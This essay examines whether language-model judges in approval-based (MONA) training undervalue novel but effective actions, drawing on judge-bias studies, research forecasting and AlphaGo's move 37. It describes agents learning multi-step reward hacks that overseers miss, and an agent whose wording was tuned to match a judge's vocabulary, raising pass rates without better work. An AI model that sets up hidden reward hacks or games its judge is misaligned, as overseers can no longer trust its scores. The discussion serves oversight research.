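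Other work suggests that judges' poor agreement with people depends partly on how experimenters ask for the score. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), the judge compares each story with a reference story and analyses it before rating it. With this method, the judge's ranking of two texts matched the human assessment 75% of the time, an improvement of 15%. So a model's creativity ratings can be useful evidence of what people value. However, the judge had the reference story as a standard, and an overseer evaluating a new kind of action will often have no comparable example.

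### Following two model families through training

The studies described so far tested fully trained judges, so they don't show when the judges' preferences arose. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. The models have 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and their developers released a copy after each stage. The first copy is the base model. The second follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and the third follows direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from ranked pairs of answers. OLMo-2 has one more stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

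If preference data teaches judges to favour the familiar, the effect should appear somewhere along this path. Training did make the models' own writing less surprising. Each of the seven copies wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the base model of the other family scored them for surprise. Scores for the trained OLMo-2 models were 7.0 to 9.2% lower than for their base model, and for Zephyr the drop was 24 to 25%. Nearly all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

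Every copy then served as a judge of 200 pairs of stories, 20 for each prompt. The other family had written all of them, so no judge could favour its own family's work. Base models are bad at following instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini didn't ask for a written verdict. They showed each judge two stories, followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better, and read off the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged over both orders and fitted the equation

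p = a + b · (difference in surprise score) + c · (difference in log length)

where p is the probability of choosing the first story. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is equal. As a check of basic competence, each judge also had to choose between intact stories and the same stories with their words in random order.

| Judge | b, when asked which is "better" | Chose intact over scrambled story, asked for "better" | Chose intact over scrambled story, asked for "more creative" |
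|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Training barely moved OLMo-2's judges toward predictable stories, with b going from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the final one. For a typical pair of stories, which differed by 0.40 nats per token, this raises the probability of choosing the more predictable one by about half a percentage point. Zephyr's judges moved in the opposite direction. The only value of b in the table that is clearly different from zero is for OLMo-2's base model, which had not yet been trained on preference data. If that judge does favour familiar text, typicality bias in later preference data can't be the reason.

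With only ten prompts, the study cannot rule out a modest effect. After seeing the main results, Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated one-sided 95% upper bounds on how far training might have moved a judge toward predictable stories. The largest bound was 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 for pairs with the widest gaps in surprise. OLMo-2's base judge leaned toward the predictable story by about 2.6 points on an average pair, so training could have doubled that lean without the study detecting it. With so few prompts, the true limits may be wider.

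The study also could not control for story quality. Each pair compared stories from two training stages, and the later story was usually more predictable, so a judge that preferred later stories because they were better would appear to prefer predictability. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for training stage among the longer stories, the values of b for OLMo-2's last two judges changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. They therefore make no claim about whether trained judges favour or disfavour predictable writing.

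They tried to solve the problem by having one Zephyr model write pairs of equally good stories that differed in predictability. Asking the model for a story it would produce less than 10% of the time didn't make the story less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, did lower predictability, and so did choosing the least predictable of the ordinary stories, but both methods produced some of the illogical stories described earlier. No set of pairs met the quality standard they had fixed in advance, so they never showed these pairs to a judge.

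The results conflict with the earlier studies less than they seem to. Wataoka and colleagues asked whether judges favor predictable answers more than people do, while this experiment asked whether training increases that preference. A judge could have a stable preference from the start, as OLMo-2's estimates suggest. The experiment does weaken the idea that preference tuning makes a judge more conventional, at least for small models reading short stories.

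Training did have a large effect on one question. When asked which text was "more creative", both base models nearly always chose the intact story over its scrambled words. Every trained judge failed this test. Most of them usually answered "A" whichever text came first, but Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Anyone hoping to offset a judge's conservatism by asking it to reward creativity would first need to check that it can still tell coherent text from nonsense.

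The judges also often failed to detect when a story answered a different prompt. When asked which story was better, they chose the one that fitted the prompt only 50 to 70% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but a judge with this weakness would oversee agents poorly, because whether an action is useful depends on the situation.

### From familiar text to conventional actions

An agent tends to write all its proposals in a similar style. That style will be familiar to a judge from the same model family whether the agent proposes to read the error log or to halve the tests, so the advantage that Awuni and colleagues measured would help both proposals about equally. A preference for predictable wording affects the choice between two actions only to the extent that one is worded more predictably than the other.

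That difference may be tiny. In the earlier example of a 100-token plan, one odd decision raised the surprise score from 1.00 to 1.08 nats per token. With the value of b for OLMo-2's base judge, that increase would change the probability of choosing the plan by less than half a percentage point. Doubling the preference would bring the change to about one point. These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from small judges comparing stories, but a preference of this size could hardly explain why a judge would give the log 0.8 and the halving plan 0.4. It could still affect training by teaching the agent to describe whatever it does in the style the judge prefers.

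A judge can also give a plainly worded plan a lower score because few programmers would try it. Studies that measure only the predictability of text would mostly miss this. To detect it, an experimenter could write both plans in plain and in odd wording and have the judge score all four versions. If odd wording lowers the score of both plans, the judge prefers plain wording. If the halving plan scores lower than the other plan in both wordings, the judge is responding to the action itself, and the experimenter would then need to run both plans, as in the equal-score test, to check whether the lower score was a mistake.

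## Do language-model judges prefer familiar actions and plans?

No study appears to have run the equal-score test on an agent's actions. The test requires three facts about each action: the score a judge gave it in advance, how unusual it was, and how well it worked when tried. Several recent studies collected two of the three. Most concern machine-learning research, where agents propose far more experiments than anyone can run and developers want a model to pick the promising ones beforehand.

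### Choosing experiments before running them

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a source of approval rewards. A research agent improves a machine-learning program by repeatedly editing its best version. At each step, the agent drafts 15 possible edits, and a language model compares them in a knockout tournament to choose which one to run. The model sees the plans, the code and the scores of earlier versions, but no results for the 15 candidates. On a benchmark of 20 research tasks, using the model's choices raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result. Running all 15 edits and keeping the one that did best in validation gave 0.748, so the model's choices produced about 40% of the available gain.

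To develop the judge, Foster and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of edits from earlier runs. They counted an edit as the better of the pair if it, or any version descended from it, reached the higher test score. This measure is close to the long-run usefulness that an approval reward should capture. But Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier agents had spent more effort on edits that scored well early. This gave those edits more chances to reach a high score. An unusual edit that needed several rounds of repair could count as worse simply because no agent had repaired it, and a judge that learned from such records would learn to underrate edits that score poorly at first.

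Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave Claude Opus 5 a description of a research setup and a proposed change to it, and asked it to predict how much the change would help. They compared its predictions with measured gains from 2,653 experiments they had run. Across five setups, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains averaged 0.506, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. It rose to 0.774 when the model could also read the results of earlier experiments in the same setup.

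One of the study's examples suggests that the model can recognize when a usually helpful change will fail. The proposed change was a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, and a simple statistical method that averages over similar past experiments predicted a gain of 0.018 on the study's measure. But this setup already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. The language model had predicted a drop of 0.035 without seeing any past records. This single case shows a judge marking down a change with a good record elsewhere, and it may be harder for a judge to favor a change that has no record at all.

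The correlations in this study pool common and rare changes, so a judge could achieve them while consistently underrating the rare ones. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides its results by type of solution, but not by how rare the solution is. Models had to choose the better of two machine-learning programs without running either. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 was right 62.0% of the time on traditional algorithms and 57.7% on modern ones.

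This gap is not evidence of bias, because a model can be less accurate on one group of programs without favouring the other. It could still matter for training, since shrinkage penalises the best actions most where a judge is least reliable. Modern algorithms are not unusual, though, so accuracy on solutions that almost nobody uses could be higher or lower than 57.7%.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a case in which the plainer choice was correct. People comparing two programs favoured the one that used a complex neural network, while the model chose the one that used LightGBM, a standard tool that combines many small decision trees. LightGBM did better because there was too little data for the neural network. A preference for standard methods will often look like good judgment, and it will be good judgment on many tasks.

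### Forecasting the success of new ideas

Some studies of research ideas address the question more directly because they separate new ideas from established ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same paper. They gave a model a summary of each method, without the results, and asked it to predict which would win on most of the paper's benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of 1,585 pairs, about as good as guessing. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77.0%.

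Wen and colleagues found that, before tuning, the model was biased toward older ideas when it could search for related papers but read only their abstracts. Its accuracy on 600 pairs of ideas fell from 42.0% to 38.8%. Giving it summaries of the full papers instead reduced the bias and raised accuracy to 53.0%. (Accuracy can fall below 50% because they counted a prediction as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas.) Wen and colleagues don't explain the bias, but it may arise because older methods have abstracts that promote their successes and new methods don't. If so, a judge could pick up the same bias whenever it looks for precedents before scoring an action.

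The tuned system seems free of this preference, since its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea was better. Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest hundreds of features that the system might be relying on, and they kept 289 that split the test pairs reasonably evenly. For each feature, they compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the better idea had more of the feature with its accuracy on pairs where the worse idea did.

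| Feature of the idea | Accuracy when the better idea had more of it | Accuracy when the worse idea had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| New conceptual frameworks | 81.6% | 61.2% |
| Tailoring to a specific domain or task | 80.6% | 62.0% |
| New model architectures | 81.2% | 73.5% |
| Advanced probability and mathematics | 79.7% | 73.8% |

The system did worst when an idea with a newer conceptual framework lost, so if anything it favored novelty. This may be justified, since a forecaster should rate ideas higher when they have features that usually accompany success.

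Published papers are a poor guide to how often that happens, though, because researchers seldom publish a new method that lost to the old one. Most of the new ideas in these pairs have therefore already been screened for success, unlike an agent's raw proposals. A judge tuned on published results could overrate new ideas as a result, while one that relies on abstracts could underrate them.

Wen and colleagues ran a small test without this filter. They took unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing, and paired each with the baseline it was meant to improve on. The tuned system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Every pair set a new idea against an established one, so the errors could show whether the system overrated or underrated the new ideas, but 33 pairs are too few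 to tell. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of comparison, partly because an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail.

### Human reviewers

People, the obvious alternative to a language-model overseer, also find this hard. Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs of ideas to 25 specialists in language-model research. The majority vote of five specialists was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the tuned system was right on 64.4%.

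Reviewers may also expect too much of new ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas written by either experts or a language model. In an earlier round, reviewers who read only the proposals had rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. Other reviewers then assessed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas, including those for effectiveness, fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas.

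Novel ideas may have looked better on paper than they proved in practice, which would be the reverse of the bias at issue here. The study does not establish this, because it compared ideas by author rather than by novelty. A language model's ideas may fall further short of expectations when carried out because they are vague about details or rest on unrealistic assumptions, and a conventional idea with those faults would fall just as short.

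*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) suggests the opposite. In the grant competition it describes, highly novel proposals received lower scores. The researchers randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, who each scored 15, for a total of 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the earlier literature.

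Reviewers were assigned at random, so harsher reviewers on the novel proposals can't explain the lower scores. The novel proposals may still have been worse, however. The experiment didn't compare the results of carrying out the proposals, so the reviewers may have been biased against novelty or may have been right to expect less. It does show that human reviewers, like language models, can give novel proposals lower scores.

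### Code and reasoning that look right

A judge can also favour conventional actions by scoring them too high. Training depends on which action scores higher, so overrating a conventional action can do the same damage as underrating an unusual one.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports several cases from a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. One package requested memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would crash the program under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised it as idiomatic and conventionally named, while a human expert gave it 1. Another codebase never closed its subscriptions to events, so it slowly filled the memory. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the human expert gave it 2. A third discarded every error without reporting it, which the judge praised as defensive.

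These cases show that tidy, idiomatic code can earn a high score despite a serious fault. They don't show that the judge prefers conventional code, because none of Wahi's cases involves sound code written in an unusual way, so the judge may be lenient toward everything. All the models came from one family. Human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 codebases in the benchmark, and a model supplied the reference scores for the rest.

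Wahi's evidence about explanations is more direct. In a contract review, an agent's verdict that a clause was invalid matched the human reference, but its reason was different, though compatible. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. Later, a program that automatically rewrote the agent's instructions made it open every explanation with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding bad clauses.

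So wording alone can change a judge's scores much more than the studies of predictable text suggest. But this judge was comparing each explanation with a reference, and similarity to the reference was part of what it scored. An overseer reading a new plan normally has no reference answer, so unfamiliar wording could affect its judgment much less.

Mathematical reasoning would be a good place to look for a penalty on unusual solutions, because many problems have both a standard solution and rare ones that are equally correct, and process reward models score each step of a solution. Existing work mostly concerns a different error. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), these models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, partly because correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in their training data. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via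 Process Reward Model* (2025) describes how a model trained on such scores may learn to analyse the given conditions thoroughly, which earns high scores, but then draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Both findings fit a judge that responds to how a step looks, but neither concerns a correct step that few mathematicians would take. Researchers could test how judges score such steps fairly easily, by collecting several correct solutions to each problem and comparing the scores for common and rare steps. A competent judge can check a step's correctness from the written solution, so consistently lower scores for rare correct steps would be good evidence of bias in judging correctness. They would not show how the judge predicts usefulness.

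### Recognising novelty and valuing it

A judge has to notice that an action is unusual before it can assign it a lower prior. Language models seem able to notice this. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) had GPT-5 rate 300 attempts at machine-learning competitions on a scale from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). For each attempt, GPT-5 read the plan, the code and everything the same agent or competitor had tried before. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those of three trained annotators who used the same scale.

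A judge that recognises a plan as novel may not value it. It could see that programmers rarely look for a bug by deleting half of the tests, and give that plan a low score for that reason. Bhushan and colleagues asked GPT-5 only how novel each attempt was and used the competition's own scoring to measure how useful it was, so the correlation of 0.73 doesn't show whether GPT-5 would approve of a novel attempt. The ratings also measured novelty within a single run, so an agent that turned to a textbook method after five unusual ones could get a high rating.

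In their results, changes in novelty from one attempt to the next had almost no relation to changes in performance. The correlation was −0.02 for an agent running on GPT-5 and −0.11 for human competitors. These figures give little support for routinely deducting points for novelty or awarding a bonus for it. But the analysis included only attempts that ran and produced a valid score, which the GPT-5 agent managed 45% of the time. If novel attempts crash more often, the figures make them look more effective than they are.

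Bhushan and colleagues also compared each attempt with what people had done in the same competition, using between 877 and 3,747 public solutions per task. This comparison comes closer to measuring whether an action is conventional. Among human medalists, average novelty rose from 0.29 for bronze to 0.74 for gold. The GPT-5 agent averaged 1.42, nearly twice the gold-medal average, but only 21% of its runs did well enough for any medal.

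As with the Go professionals, the difference presumably arises because skilled people discard most of their unusual ideas before trying them. A fair test of a judge therefore has to use the agent's own proposals.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Suppose an experimenter runs the equal-score test on 400 software bugs, each saved at a point where the agent has to choose its next step.

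For each bug, several agents write a few hundred proposals, and the experimenter groups those that would do the same thing. Twenty experienced programmers then write down what they would do first about the same bug. An action counts as conventional if at least four of them name it and unusual if none do. This cut-off is rough, because an action that none of the 20 name could still be the first choice of as many as 14% of such programmers. A separate writer puts all the proposals into the same plain style and length, keeping any argument the agent gave, so that wording doesn't distinguish conventional proposals from unusual ones.

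Each judge estimates the probability that the agent will repair the project within a fixed number of steps, and the prompt states which agent will continue. The judge separately rates whether the action is acceptable, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a low estimate. It gives its reasons before its score. Wahi found that putting the reasons first, with the scoring instructions unchanged, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. The experiment should include judges from several model families and use their scores as training would, without extra averaging or correction.

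**Outcomes.** Scoring a proposal takes far fewer resources than running it, so the experimenter scores every proposal and runs a selection. Unusual proposals will probably cluster at low scores and conventional ones at high scores, leaving few pairs with similar scores. The experimenter can therefore match each unusual proposal with a conventional one that has nearly the same score, from the same bug where possible. Selecting on the score doesn't distort the test, because the test compares actions at equal scores. The selection must not use any other sign of quality, and it must include proposals that the judge would have rejected. The same agent then finishes the task from each chosen first step. A repair counts only if it passes hidden tests and breaks nothing else in the project.

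**Sample size.** If about half of the attempts succeed, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points with 80% probability takes roughly 1,570 attempts in each group. Five unusual and five conventional proposals per bug, each attempted once, would give 2,000 attempts in each group. One attempt per proposal is enough because the test compares group averages. Proposals for the same bug share its difficulty, so the uncertainty calculation has to cluster attempts by bug rather than treat all 4,000 as independent.

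**Analysis.** The main equation is

P(success) = f(score) + δ · unusual

where "unusual" is 1 for an unusual action and 0 for a conventional one, and f is a flexible curve relating scores to success. A δ of 0.05 means that the judge undervalues unusual actions by 5 percentage points, and a negative δ means that it is too generous to them. The experimenter should settle in advance how small a gap would count as no bias, and should also check whether δ changes with the score, since a judge could be fair to mediocre unusual proposals and unfair to the best ones.

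A positive δ would not show what caused it. Two checks described earlier would narrow down the cause. An agent that follows standard practice could finish a random part of the sample, and the judge could also score oddly worded versions of some proposals.

Even an unbiased judge can rank a novel effective action below a conventional one, so the experiment also needs to measure how often this happens. For 100 of the bugs, the experimenter could run the conventional action the judge ranks highest and several unusual ones 50 times each. The experimenter would use the first 25 runs of each action to identify unusual actions that seem better, and the other 25 to estimate how effective they are. Using the same runs for both would make actions that succeeded by chance look more effective than they are.

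This is practical for bugs that an agent can fix in minutes. The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected took an average of about 65 hours each on a high-end processor, so 4,000 new ones would take about 260,000 hours of processor time. But their records contain predictions and measured results for 598 proposed changes that the model had not seen. Someone could sort those changes by how rarely practitioners make them, then compare the measured gains of rare and common changes that had the same predicted gain. This would reveal only a large bias, because the cases are few and spread over five setups with different measures of success.

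The experiment could also be run in Go with little work, because researchers already have measures of a move's rarity and value and would need only the language model's scores. But a model that is bad at evaluating Go positions would undervalue brilliant moves for reasons unrelated to their novelty, so the experimenter would first have to confirm that it can judge ordinary moves.

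## Move 37 and what an expert overseer could have approved

Go also provides the best-known example of a novel effective action. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the right side, a move called a shoulder hit. Shoulder hits are common, but professionals rarely played them against a stone that far from the edge, because doing so helps the opponent secure territory along the side.

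### How unlikely the move was, and how experts reacted

The 1 in 10,000 estimate for move 37 comes from Google, which published it just after the match. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, so people do occasionally find such moves.

The figure measures how rare the move was, not how good. About 325 points on the board were still empty, and a professional would seriously consider only a handful of them. Many of the others were probably about as unlikely as move 37, and most of those would have been bad moves. An overseer who knew only that the move was rare would have been right to expect a bad move.

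Not all of AlphaGo's unusual moves were good. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, the program played some strange moves late in the fourth game that lost points. Filan notes that modern Go programs do rate move 37 as correct. But move 37 is famous partly because it worked, so we can't use it to estimate how often an overseer would be wrong to reject such moves.

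The official English-language commentators were Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, and Chris Garlock, an amateur. One called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, found it odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the black stones already on the board. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, he says he had thought the program was merely a machine calculating probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

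All of these people had reason to take AlphaGo seriously, since it had beaten Fan 5–0 the previous October and Lee the day before. They might have dismissed the same move if a club player had made it. An overseer scoring an agent early in training has no such record to consult.

### Could approval have taught it?

Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA because the foresight behind it surprised people. They think no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous the move was. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalls that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

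Go gives no reward until the game ends, so under MONA only approval could favour the 37th move. AlphaGo had a neural network that predicted the winner from any position, and the program had improved by playing against versions of itself and learning from the results. Under MONA, an overseer's opinion would have to replace those learned predictions.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, questioned the example in his June 2025 interview with Lindner. He pointed out that when Lee came back to the board and saw the move, he sat and thought hard rather than treating it as a blunder. The commentators also seemed to understand the move fairly well after seeing it. Filan thinks some opening moves are harder cases, because Go programs have overturned much of what players believed about how to start a game.

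In his account, a player sees one of these opening moves and thinks it is easy to punish. The program answers with a move the player had not considered. After this has happened two more times, the player realises that the punishment doesn't work and that the opening move was better than it looked. This may take about ten moves, in a game that typically lasts 200. An overseer who assumed that an ordinary player would take over after the first move would miss the program's answers and score that move too low.

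Lindner first suggested that a human expert would probably have given move 37 a low rating. Filan agreed for a 5-dan amateur, a good club player much weaker than a professional, but thought that a top professional of 2016 might have rated it highly. Lindner then proposed having a team of experts debate the move, arguing that people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing brilliant ones. He conceded that the team would miss some exceptionally good moves, but thought that relying on its approval might still produce a player well above human level. He sees the same difference in research, where he often recognises a student's proposal as a great idea that he would not have had himself.

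Even if Lindner is right that evaluating is easier, it may still be too hard. If a panel gave move 37 a 52% chance of winning and a routine move 55%, training would favour the routine move, even if nobody on the panel thought move 37 was a blunder. Filan said that the people who saw move 37 did not understand why it was the best move.

The second game also gives some reason to doubt that the experts could have made such fine distinctions. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis said at the press conference that the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances rose steadily through the second half of the game, and Lee resigned when he was more than ten points behind. People can be poor judges of ideas even if they are far better at judging ideas than at having them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, specialists who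 judged pairs of research ideas did no better than chance.

### Three grades of unfamiliarity

Whether approval can teach an unfamiliar action depends on when an overseer would recognise its merit.

The mildest case is an action that nobody would propose but that an expert would approve on seeing it. Such actions are no obstacle to MONA, because the agent proposes them and the overseer only has to score them. Lindner's students, for example, bring him ideas that he would not have proposed but approves when he sees them.

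A harder case is an action that seems to have an obvious flaw. Nobody would approve it on sight, but an overseer who examines the apparent flaw before giving a score might. Examples include Filan's opening moves and the halving plan, which looks careless until someone works out that it needs only about nine rounds.

The hardest case is an action that nobody would approve even after study. Study can include debate, reading ahead or listening to the agent's explanation, but not waiting to see how the attempt turns out. If the reasons for an action are too long or complicated for any available overseer to check, approval will stay low however good the action is. Only such actions set a firm limit on what an agent can learn from approval.

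Whether an expert overseer could have approved move 37 depends on what counts as approval. Fan saw the point of the move within seconds, so an expert could understand it. But scoring it above every alternative may have required calculations that no person could do, and if so, Farquhar and colleagues are right that MONA could not have taught it. Nobody asked the experts to rank the alternatives before the game continued, so their reactions don't show whether they could have scored it highest.

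The limit can also move as overseers learn. The LessWrong forum post *what was so great about move 37* argues that strategies no human would think of should be explainable at least in principle, perhaps well enough for people to replicate them after enough study. Studies of Go and chess professionals offer some evidence of how far this is possible.

### Experts who learned from superhuman programs

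Professional Go players changed their minds quickly. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes Song Taegon, a Korean professional, as saying after the fourth game that people had begun to rethink moves they used to regard as bad.

The records that Shin and colleagues analysed suggest that this rethinking improved professional play. Move quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. After superhuman programs arrived, novel moves improved by about 1.11 percentage points of winning chance and other moves by about 0.60.

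Professionals seem to have learned something general about which moves are good, rather than only memorising the programs' moves. Quality rose similarly among the roughly 60% of their moves that did not match the program's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, too late in the game for memorised answers, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred moves.

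Shin and colleagues compared play before and after the programs arrived, and they leave open whether greater novelty caused the improvement. They also measured which moves professionals chose, not how professionals scored other players' moves. Better players are probably better judges, but this is an inference. The professionals also learned from programs that could learn from the results of games. If developers had trained those programs only on the approval of professionals in 2016, the programs might never have found the moves that changed the professionals' minds.

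In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach experts ideas directly from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns that corresponded to ideas behind its plans, then kept the ones that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples.

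Four leading grandmasters each chose moves in puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, with four puzzles per idea. They then saw AlphaZero's choices for the same puzzles, along with its main lines of calculation, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer was scored as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

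| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player's gain was only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Since Schut and colleagues had discarded ideas that another program could not learn, the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn.

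One puzzle shows how an explanation can change an expert's mind. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where an enemy pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to a square it could have reached at once. The detour draws the pawn forward, which leaves a weakness near the enemy king, though it looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the second square, but called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing its calculations. This player solved none of the four puzzles based on that idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

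Even after the lesson, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect the players fell back on strategies they knew better. If so, these grandmasters thought of the right move but did not approve it, which counts against Lindner's view that evaluating is the easy part.

In one such case, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because the opponent could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep an advantage in pieces. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook was badly placed on that square. The grandmaster had relied on a punishment that didn't work, the same mistake Filan describes in Go openings. Schut and colleagues think players may simply need more examples to learn this idea. The grandmasters had limited time and could not test their objections against the program, so a wrong answer does not mean the move was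 beyond an expert's understanding.

### An amateur as overseer

Filan proposed a more direct test to Lindner, which would train a program like AlphaGo on approval from a weaker overseer and measure how much stronger than the overseer it became. Filan suggested using an existing Go program about as good as a 5-dan amateur as the overseer, rather than people, and perhaps trying a version in which it could look some moves ahead. Lindner called it a great proposal and said that such systems are no longer very hard to train, since open-source versions of AlphaGo exist. Filan expected the experiment to need a lot of computing power but thought that a graduate student could do it, possibly with computers lent by volunteers.

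The experimenter's definition of the amateur's estimate determines what the experiment would show. The estimate could be the share of games that 5-dan players would win from a position if they finished the game themselves. Under this definition, Farquhar and colleagues' proof applies, and a perfectly trained program would play at least as well as the amateurs. But the estimate would contain no misjudgment of unusual positions, so the experiment would test only how much weaker the program's play becomes when its moves are valued as if an amateur will take over.

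The estimate could instead be what 5-dan players believe about a position, including any mistaken dislike of unfamiliar ones. This would test for the preference at issue. An ordinary Go program of 5-dan strength might be a poor substitute for the players, because it may not make the same mistakes. A model trained on amateurs' ratings of positions would be closer. With this kind of estimate, the proof would no longer guarantee anything, and the program being trained might become good at reaching positions that amateurs overrate. It could even end up weaker than the amateurs.

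The experimenter should also check what kind of moves the program learns, because it could become much stronger than its overseer just by choosing more reliably among moves that amateurs often play. The experiment would show that approval had taught novel effective actions only if the program played moves that amateurs rarely choose and that KataGo rates above the usual ones.

A smaller experiment could test the claim about move 37. Today's professionals can't serve as overseers because they all know the move, but an experimenter could train models to evaluate positions as players of different ranks would, using only material from before March 2016. Each model would then score every legal move in the position before move 37. If even the models of top professionals ranked move 37 well below the alternatives, that would support Farquhar and colleagues, at least for overseers who score moves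 on sight. If those models ranked it first, Filan's doubts about the example would be justified.

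## Does a preference for conventional actions make agents safer?

An overseer who rejects move 37 because its point is hard to see may also reject the first step of a plan to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing such moves in return for that protection. Research on oversight mostly aims to widen the range of strategies that experts can understand, while MONA is designed to keep the agent within that range.

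Their case for safety comes down to four premises:

1. An agent trained on results can find harmful plans that nobody detects.
2. The first steps of such a plan look odd or pointless.
3. An overseer gives odd or pointless steps lower scores, even without spotting the plan.
4. An agent trained on each step's own score has no reason to take a step that scores lower than an alternative.

If all four premises hold, training will not teach the agent such a plan, even if nobody knows the plan exists. A judge's preference for conventional actions matters only to the third premise. Lindner explained the second and third premises to Filan, saying that the steps that set up a reward hack often look very weird for the task, and that an overseer who suspected nothing would still see no reason to favour them.

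Suppose a coding agent can begin with an ordinary step that the judge scores 0.55 or a set-up step that it scores 0.50. The ordinary step leads to a later reward of 0.6 on average, while the set-up step lets the agent get a later reward of 1 by cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the later reward to the judge's score, so it favours the set-up step, by 1.50 to 1.15. MONA favours the ordinary step because it counts only the judge's score. If the judge gave both steps 0.50, MONA would favour neither, and the agent's choice would depend on its existing habits. Farquhar and colleagues expect that opaque strategies would usually take extra effort, which should help the ordinary step in such a tie.

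### The incentive theorem

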